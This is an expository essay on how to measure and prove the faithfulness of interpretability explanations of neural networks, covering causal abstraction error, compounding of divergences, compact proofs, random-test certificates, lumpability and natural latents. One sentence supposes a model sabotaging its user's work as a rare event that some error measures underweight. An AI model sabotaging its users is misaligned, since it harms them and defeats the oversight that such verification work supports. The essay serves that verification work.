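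An average error of 1 percent could mean a slight mismatch in every test or a complete failure in one test out of a hundred. A measure that compares only outputs can also miss an error entirely. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that computes m = 2x and outputs m + 3. The proposed explanation computes m = 3x and outputs 2m/3 + 3. If we replace m in each with its own value from a run on another input, the two outputs still match, although the explanation has the wrong value of m for every input except 0.

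Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called causal abstraction error, which can compare intermediate variables and perturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. In small controlled tests, it detected all six flawed explanations, while interchange intervention accuracy detected two. The researchers built the test systems themselves and knew the right map for each, so the result applies to checking a given map, not to finding one.

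### Two small steps that make a large one

KL divergence is a common measure of how far one set of predictions is from another. If P(x) is the probability that the more detailed model gives to outcome x, and Q(x) is the simpler model's probability, the divergence is

Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose a detailed model gives an event a probability of 0.01, an intermediate model gives it 0.0001, and a simple model gives it e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

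| Comparison | KL divergence (nats) | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed and intermediate | 0.04 | 0.0099 |
| Intermediate and simple | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Detailed and simple | 9.94 | 0.0100 |

The error at each step is small, but the error from the detailed model to the simple one is about 70 times the sum of the two. The simple model's probability for the event is wrong by an enormous factor. This mistake adds little to the error measured against the intermediate model, which assigns the event a very low probability. The detailed model assigns the event a probability 100 times as high, so the same mistake adds about 100 times as much to the error measured against it.

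Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show the same effect in a model of a room with two air conditioners. Each has 100 settings, and together they determine the temperature, on a scale from 1 to 100. The first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the next removes the influence of the other. When both are set to 100, the simplifications have KL divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52. The original predicts a temperature above 1 in 39 percent of cases, and the final model does so in about 1 percent. (The paper prints 0.01 percent, but its formulas give 1.2 percent.)

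Rischel and Weichwald prove that the overall divergence can be arbitrarily large, however small we require the divergence of each step to be.

### Measures whose errors add

Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen-Shannon distance instead. If a fair coin picks one of two models and we see only an outcome drawn from that model, the distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome gives us about which model was picked. It is 0 if the models make the same predictions and 1 if their predictions never overlap. Rischel and Weichwald define the error of an abstraction as the largest such distance over all the interventions that the simpler model allows. For the air conditioners, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole abstraction has an error of 0.37. They prove that the error of the whole never exceeds the sum of the errors of its steps.

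The proof needs two properties. The first is the triangle inequality, meaning the direct distance from A to C is never greater than the distance through B. The second is that translating two sets of predictions with the same map never moves them further apart. Ordinary distance between activations has only the first property. If a reconstruction is off by 0.1 and the next layer multiplies its input by 3, the error becomes 0.3. Small reconstruction errors at each layer therefore don't guarantee a small error at the output.

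Méloux and colleagues prove a similar bound for errors averaged over many interventions. They use total variation distance, which for a single event is just the difference in probability. If B is an approximate abstraction of A, and C is an approximate abstraction of B, then

error(A, C) ≤ error(A, B) + error(B, C)

The bound holds only if the distributions of interventions match across levels. Suppose the features match the activations exactly, and an algorithm matches the features except under one kind of intervention, which makes up 1 percent of the tests on the features. The two errors are 0 and 0.01. But if half of the interventions on activations translate into that kind, the algorithm can be wrong about the activations half of the time. Researchers can't add the error from one study's reconstruction score to the error from another study's algorithm score unless the tests correspond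 in this way.

A version of the bound for KL divergence has an extra term that depends on the largest logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities. In the example above, that logarithm is about 991, so the bound permits an extra error of almost 20, which is too large to be useful. Total variation avoids this problem by giving little weight to rare events. The total variation distance between the detailed and simple models is 0.01, although the simple model treats a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. If that event is the model sabotaging its user's work, total variation may be the wrong measure to use, even though its errors add simply.

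The sum of the errors at each step is only an upper limit on the total error, because errors can cancel. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, point out that a second abstraction can undo the mistake of the first and leave no overall error. A good match between the first and last levels is therefore not evidence that the levels between them are correct.

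### Links that pass separately and fail together

These bounds concern several descriptions of one system, not the chaining of several effects within one description. Zennaro and colleagues prove that an abstraction can be exactly right about the effects of X on Y and of Y on Z, yet wrong about the effect of X on Z. In their counterexample, X influences Z directly as well as through Y, and the simpler model leaves out the direct link.

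For example, let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let Y copy X, and let Z be 1 if X and Y differ and 0 otherwise. If we set Y ourselves, X still varies at random, so Z is 1 half of the time whichever value we choose. In the simpler model, Y copies X and Z is a coin flip, and this model passes both tests. But if we set X to 1, Y becomes 1 and Z is always 0, while the simpler model still predicts a coin flip.

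Zennaro and colleagues show that joint interventions can fail in the same way. Suppose an output is 1 when exactly one of two independent random bits is on. Setting either bit alone leaves a 50 percent chance that the output is 1, so a model in which neither bit matters passes both tests. But setting both bits determines the output. In each of these cases, a test of one link averages over everything else that varies, and intervening elsewhere changes that average. A researcher who has checked every connection in a circuit separately still needs to test the circuit as a whole.

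### Covering more inputs or being more accurate

Errors can also be unevenly spread over inputs. Pîslar and colleagues ask what it means if 70 percent of interchange interventions succeed. The algorithm could be mostly right, completely misleading about the network, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on the rest. Each test uses a base input and a source input. If the algorithm applied to 84 percent of inputs, and tests succeeded when both inputs were in that group and failed otherwise, the accuracy would be 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71 percent.

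Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. In layers 1 to 4, they found a separate variable for each number. By layer 11, only the total remained. In the layers between, several hypotheses fit partially, such as "the network has added the first two numbers and still has to add the third", but only the trivial hypothesis that some part of the activations determines the total was fully accurate. It was fully accurate in every layer but did not explain how the network adds.

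They solve this by assigning different inputs to different algorithms. In a combined model, the network might add the first two numbers first on some inputs and the last two first on others. The remaining inputs, where what the network does is unknown, go to the trivial hypothesis. They call the share of inputs that a nontrivial algorithm covers the strength of the explanation. To build a combined model, they test each algorithm on every pair of inputs, then repeatedly pick the one that can cover the most unassigned inputs while staying above a chosen accuracy.

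In layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required accuracy was between 90 and 100 percent. At 80 percent, the advantage disappeared. The researchers found the same pattern on a logic task with 64 inputs, such as "not (not true and false)". Here are the shares of inputs covered in layer 10 with perfect accuracy:

| Explanation of the logic task | Inputs covered at 100% accuracy |
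|---|---|
| Single algorithms | 50% or less |
| One combination, based on the first value before and after its "not" | 75% |
| A combination that includes a variable from De Morgan's laws | 88% |

When the required accuracy was 80 percent, every explanation covered all 64 inputs. Reporting only the coverage or only the accuracy would therefore hide most of the difference between the explanations.

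The coverage figures also overstate how much the explanations cover. The accuracy requirement applies to pairs of inputs assigned to the same algorithm, so an explanation that covers 75 percent of inputs covers at most 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 percent, of pairs. The procedure picks inputs by how well they score, not by a rule such as "when the first number is at most 3", so it shows where an algorithm fits but not why the network would use it there. A list of inputs is enough for a task with only 64 of them, but for ordinary text we would need a rule for determining which algorithm applies to an untested sentence.

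### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure an explanation by the lower limit it helps to prove on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. Running the network on every input would give the exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impractical. An explanation might let us prove a useful limit with far less computation.

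Each of their proofs combines a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a number with a mathematical argument that, for any network of the same design, this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes the worst possible value, so a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to a number that is smaller by 1, so most of its attention goes to the largest, and it then copies what it attends to.

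There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A proof that uses only part of the explanation only has to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all such inputs made from the numbers in a sequence, it is also right on that sequence. Shorter proofs don't check these combinations one by one, but they rely on the whole explanation.

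| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without grouping shared terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The score is always 0, but adding the worst case (the lowest value) of each term gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because the two worst cases assume different values of y. Grouping the shared parts before taking the worst case reduces this underestimate, and in the table it doubled the guarantee.

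Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption. The guarantee could therefore be used to score explanations, and it is hard to inflate because whatever an explanation omits counts against it. But the score concerns only how well an explanation predicts accuracy, so an explanation could be wrong about a detail that doesn't affect whether the answer is right without lowering its score.

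### Worst cases that compound

The main obstacle was error with no apparent structure. The attention pattern in these networks comes from multiplying several matrices. The product's largest component is about 620 times as large as the next, so ignoring the rest causes little error. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification was also accurate, but nothing in the explanation ruled out the leftover errors reinforcing each other. The worst-case limit on the total error was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

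The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. If 100 steps each shift a result by 0.01, the total shift can reach 1, but it is typically about 0.1 if the shifts are independent and equally likely to go up or down. The gap can be much larger when errors pass through layers. If each of ten layers can at most double an incoming error, an error at the start could grow by a factor of up to 1,024 in the worst case, even if the layers usually shrink it.

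Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound in a neural network. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. Their networks were very small and had no MLP layers, and they could not find a shorter way to verify the copying step. The experiment shows that an explanation can shorten a proof, but the compounding problem is likely to be worse in a deep network with more unexplained parts.

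### Certificates from random tests

We can also settle for a guarantee that holds with high probability, by drawing interventions at random and counting failures. For n independent tests, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with 95 percent confidence,

true accuracy ≥ observed accuracy − √(ln 20 / 2n)

If an algorithm correctly predicts the network's output in 950 of 1,000 interchange interventions, its accuracy over all interventions from the same distribution is at least 91.1 percent. If it never fails in n tests, a sharper calculation puts the true failure rate below about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure would put the rate below 0.1 percent. Like the certificate for a sparse autoencoder's loss, these bounds apply to an average, but over interventions instead of ordinary text.

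The number of tests needed to catch a wrong explanation depends on how rarely it fails, and the size of the network doesn't enter the formula. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with transformers built to rank the numbers in a sequence. They used an explanation that was wrong only when the smallest number came first, which happens one time in 15 for a sequence of 15 numbers. Catching the mistake reliably took about 2.5 tests for each number in the sequence. An explanation that fails once in a million tests will take millions of tests to refute, even if the network is small.

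The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that researchers fixed the explanation before running them. Pairing 100 inputs in every possible way gives 10,000 interchange interventions, but only 100 independent inputs. Searching for the best explanation also weakens the guarantee. If researchers try 100 alignment maps on the same 1,000 tests and report the best, an observed accuracy of 95 percent supports a guarantee of only 88.8 percent. The formula gives no guarantee for a map trained on the test cases.

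Above all, the certificate applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. In the small equality network described earlier, the algorithm fails when we set a unit to 300, but a million interchange interventions could all succeed because none of them uses that value. Setting units to arbitrary values exposes the mismatch, but it also counts failures in states the network never reaches on its own. The right distribution depends on whether we want to predict the network's normal behavior or its behavior when someone edits it.

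A certificate still applies under similar conditions, but with a weaker limit on the failure rate. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of tests is 0.2, the failure rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points, so a certified limit of 1 percent becomes 21 percent. Usually nobody knows this distance for the text a deployed model will receive. If an attacker searches for prompts on which the explanation fails, the new distribution may not overlap with the old one, in which case the limit rises to 100 percent.

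## Conditions that guarantee a translation between levels

Several results give conditions that guarantee a translation between levels will work, whereas error bounds and random tests measure how well a proposed translation works. Some conditions guarantee correct predictions, others guarantee correct responses to interventions, and others ensure that the variables keep their meaning.

### Merging the states of a random process

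A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. A language model writing text is one example, with the text so far as the state. Merging several states into one makes the process simpler, but its next step may then depend on details that the merged state hides.

Suppose a chain has the states A, B and C, and we merge B and C. If B and C both move to A with probability 0.3, the merged process is self-contained, because the merged state moves to A with probability 0.3 whatever happened before. If B moves to A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.6, the merged state has no fixed probability of moving to A. If the chain enters B or C with equal probability and stays in that state until it returns to A, its chance of returning is 40 percent at the first step. If it doesn't return, it is more likely to be in B, so the chance falls to 33 percent at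 the next step and 28 percent at the one after. The merged process has memory, because its chance of returning depends on how long it has been away from A, even though the original chain's next move depends only on its current state.

The lumpability condition rules this out. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates the standard theorem that a Markov chain is lumpable for a given grouping of its states if and only if, for every pair of groups, all states in the first group have the same total probability of moving to the second. These shared probabilities are the merged chain's transition probabilities. The invariance condition in causal abstraction is the same idea applied to interventions.

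Atay and colleagues describe the general case with three functions. φ moves the detailed system forward one step, π merges its states, and ψ moves the merged system forward one step. The merged description is self-contained if πφ = ψπ, meaning that stepping and then merging gives the same result as merging and then stepping. We can measure a failure by how much the detailed state helps predict the next merged state once we know the current merged state. In the example with 0.2 and 0.6, this is about 0.12 bits when B and C are equally likely. This measure is also an upper limit on how much the merged process's earlier states can improve the same prediction.

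We have to know the grouping in advance. There are 115,975 ways to group 10 states and about 52 trillion ways to group 20. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that the number of possible groupings makes the definition useless for finding one, even in moderately sized chains. Symmetry can help us find a grouping. If 10 people each hold one of two opinions and any two are equally likely to meet, the people are interchangeable, so we can replace the 1,024 possible states with a count, from 0 to 10, of the people who hold the first opinion. But *Inference of higher order substitution dynamics by Markov chain lumping* (2008), which applies the method to genetic mutations, reports that the condition never holds exactly in practice.

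Lumpability would be a demanding condition for a language model. Suppose we group texts by whether the model has started to refuse a request. Every text with a refusal under way would need the same chance of returning to compliance at the next token, whatever the request was. Researchers could refute this by comparing a few texts, but no sample could confirm it for all of them. Where lumpability holds, it guarantees correct predictions about the groups from any starting state, including one a researcher sets by hand. It doesn't cover changes to the model's weights or establish what a group means.

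### Natural latents

Two people, or a person and a network, can make the same predictions while using different concepts to explain them. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about how likely every combination of two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, is. Each also has a summary variable that explains how the two pieces are related. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when Alice can be sure that her summary is recoverable from Bob's, without knowing which summary Bob uses. The answer involves two conditions:

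- **Mediation:** once we know the summary, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, so the summary accounts for all the dependence between them.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the summary, and so does X₂ alone.

A summary that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, let X₁ consist of two random bits, s and a, and let X₂ consist of s and another random bit, b. The shared bit s is a natural latent. The pair (s, a) also mediates, but it isn't redundant, because X₂ doesn't contain a. Bob can't work out a if his summary is s.

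Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediating summary determines any redundant one. Bob's summary mediates, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is fixed. What Alice computes from X₁ is then independent of what she computes from X₂. But her summary is redundant, so she always gets the same value from both. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary, so each value of Bob's summary allows only one value of Alice's.

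Conversely, if Alice's mediating summary is recoverable from every mediating summary, it must be a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ as his summary, which mediates because once we know X₁, we can't learn anything more about it from X₂. Alice's summary must therefore be recoverable from X₁, and by the same argument from X₂, so it satisfies the redundancy condition.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The data are two batches of 1,000 flips. Say Bob's summary is the bias, which mediates exactly because the flips are independent once we know it. Alice's summary is whether most flips in the first batch were heads. The second batch usually reveals this too, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The approximate version of the theorem is

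uncertainty about Alice's summary, given Bob's ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

Alice's summary translates well partly because it is coarse. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only about 0.9, so it is far from mediating between them. Bob's summary has the opposite problem. One batch provides about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, while both together provide about 4.9. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a post from July 2026, shows that this gap stays close to half a bit however long the batches are, because a second batch always halves the variance of the estimate. But the missing detail becomes finer as the batches grow, so for many purposes it won't matter.

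The post also derives a rule that holds for any summary S:

sum of the two redundancy errors = I(S; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + mediation error

Here I(S; X₁, X₂) is the information the summary carries about the data, and I(X₁; X₂) is the information the two parts share. A summary detailed enough to explain all the dependence between the parts usually carries more information than they share, and the excess appears as redundancy error. For two almost identical measurements with normally distributed noise, the larger of the mediation and redundancy errors is always at least about 0.21 bits.

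Exact natural latents are therefore rare. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* gives the example of a random bit and its copy, for which the bit itself is a natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1 percent of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but the only value we can compute with certainty from each of them separately is a constant.

It is also unclear how much the theory loses by requiring that the data determine the summary. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a partly random summary approximately meets the conditions, some deterministic summary does too. They withdrew the proof because of a fatal flaw, in an update to their accompanying post, also titled *Natural Latents*, and the question remains open.

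### Predictions that are almost the same

The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post on the theory, shows that approximate agreement is not enough. Suppose a channel carries a random million-bit message. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is nearly certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰.

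The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, so Bob's contains no information about Alice's, even though each meets both conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. One commenter objects that Alice and Bob hold different theories, and that a person and a network that learned from similar data might not differ like this. That is plausible, but then we need a better measure of similarity than KL divergence. The post offers a partial repair, using summaries built by resampling each variable from the others, but its bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

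Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, find the same problem in neural networks. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation for the text with a vector for that token. If two models always give the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, a linear map translates one model's final activations into the other's, so any linear probe would carry over. This guarantee fails if the probabilities are merely close.

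For example, suppose two image classifiers place four classes at the corners of a square. The order around the square is cat, dog, car, truck in the first model and cat, car, dog, truck in the second. If the class vectors are long, both models assign almost all probability to the right class for every image, and their predictions barely differ. With unit-length activations and class vectors of length 10, the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.0005 nats. But cat is opposite car in the first model and opposite dog in the second, and no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

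Nielsen and colleagues also found large differences between the activations of trained image classifiers with similar accuracy. They prove that a small value of a different distance, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, does guarantee similar activations. On artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure. Researchers could estimate this distance for two trained models, but the guarantee covers only the final activations, not the steps that produced them.

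*Why Care About Natural Latents?* proposes using natural latents to connect a trained network's internal concepts with a person's, but acknowledges that a faithful mapping might not exist. Researchers would have to choose how to divide the data. If they split a text in half, they could test redundancy by checking whether each half predicts the feature. Mediation is much harder to establish, because they would have to show that the halves have nothing else in common once the feature is known. The person's concept would also have to meet its own condition. A successful translation would preserve meaning, in the sense that one variable determines the other, but it wouldn't show that the network uses the variable to produce its output.

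### Blocks of variables that keep their causal role

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) is about interventions. A concept often occupies several learned variables, which together form a block. Some training methods provably recover the right blocks but leave the variables inside each one undetermined. One training run might learn variables for how far north and east an object is, and another for how far northeast and northwest. We would like a causal explanation of the first run to remain valid for the second.

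Zaghw and colleagues start with a constructive abstraction in which each concept has its own block of variables, so that setting the block sets the concept. They then apply an invertible translation of the variables into new ones. They prove that every abstraction built on these blocks still holds if the translation only changes variables within blocks and then rearranges them. Any other translation breaks at least one such abstraction, although a particular one may still hold. After the translation, researchers also have to update their record of which variables belong to which concept.

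Mixing two blocks can break the abstraction even if no information is lost. Suppose two concepts correspond to the on/off variables x₁ and x₂, and we replace these with y₁, which is on when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is on, and y₂, which equals x₂. Recovering the first concept now takes both new variables, so the concepts no longer have separate blocks. To switch the first concept off, we have to set y₁ to the current value of y₂ rather than to a fixed value.

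The theorem allows arbitrary nonlinear changes within a block, but the map only rewrites an existing, correct abstraction in new variables. This differs from using an unrestricted map to create a match between a network and an algorithm, which is possible for almost any algorithm.

In a small experiment, the researchers generated data from four numbers, two for each block, and treated one number in each block as a concept. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, then kept the four of those ten that rebuilt the data accurately. They edited a concept in the reference network and translated the edit into these four networks. The normalized error of the edited outputs was about 0.007 in the reference network and 0.009 to 0.012 in the four. Without any edit, the four networks rebuilt the data with an error of about 0.008.

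This is encouraging, but the network design matched the way the data were generated, and six of the ten networks still failed the accuracy requirement. The theorem assumes that we already know the blocks, the concepts they stand for and an exact abstraction, and it applies only to interventions that set whole blocks to fixed values. In a trained language model, researchers could test whether a map between two runs mixes proposed blocks, but they have no exact abstraction to start from. The theorem guarantees that responses to interventions are preserved, but a block misnamed in the first run will still be misnamed in the second.

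### When two networks share an interpretation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either one works. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation is a faithful abstraction of the network. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if every implementation of one is close to some implementation of the other.

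Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They take the circuit behind a behavior and alter parts of the network outside it to produce variants that should share the same interpretation. They then compare the variants' activations by how well a linear map turns one set into another. Two networks score 1 if a variant of one is as likely to resemble the other network as it is to resemble a second variant of its own, and 0 if it always resembles its own network more.

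To test the score on known algorithms, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They turned each program into 100 transformers, all at least 96 percent accurate. Networks that shared a program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs.

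They also tested models on working out whether Mary or John receives the drink. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

Proven bounds relate similarity of activations to similarity of interpretations in both directions. Similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only if each interpretation is detailed enough that all its implementations resemble one another. The bound is too loose to be useful for an interpretation like "the network solves the task somehow", whose implementations can have almost nothing in common. In the other direction, equivalent interpretations guarantee similar activations as long as a small change in the circuit can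 cause only a small change in the activations.

The proofs assume that each layer's activations predict the model's output almost linearly, and vice versa. They also depend on the chosen level of detail and on which alignment maps researchers allow. Researchers can calculate the score for a trained model, but can't easily measure how much all the implementations of an interpretation differ. They also need a circuit to generate the variants, and the circuit they find can depend heavily on their settings.

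Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. GPT-2's next-token prediction scored 0.48 when compared with its method for identifying parts of speech, slightly above the average for the four sorting programs. This score could mean the two processes share some steps, or only that their activations are somewhat similar.

Sun and Toneva hope to use equivalence to study a small model and apply the findings to a large one. If the two models are equivalent, a correct explanation of the small one would also be correct for the large one at the same level of detail. But a high equivalence score doesn't test the explanation, so a mistake about the small model would carry over to the large one.
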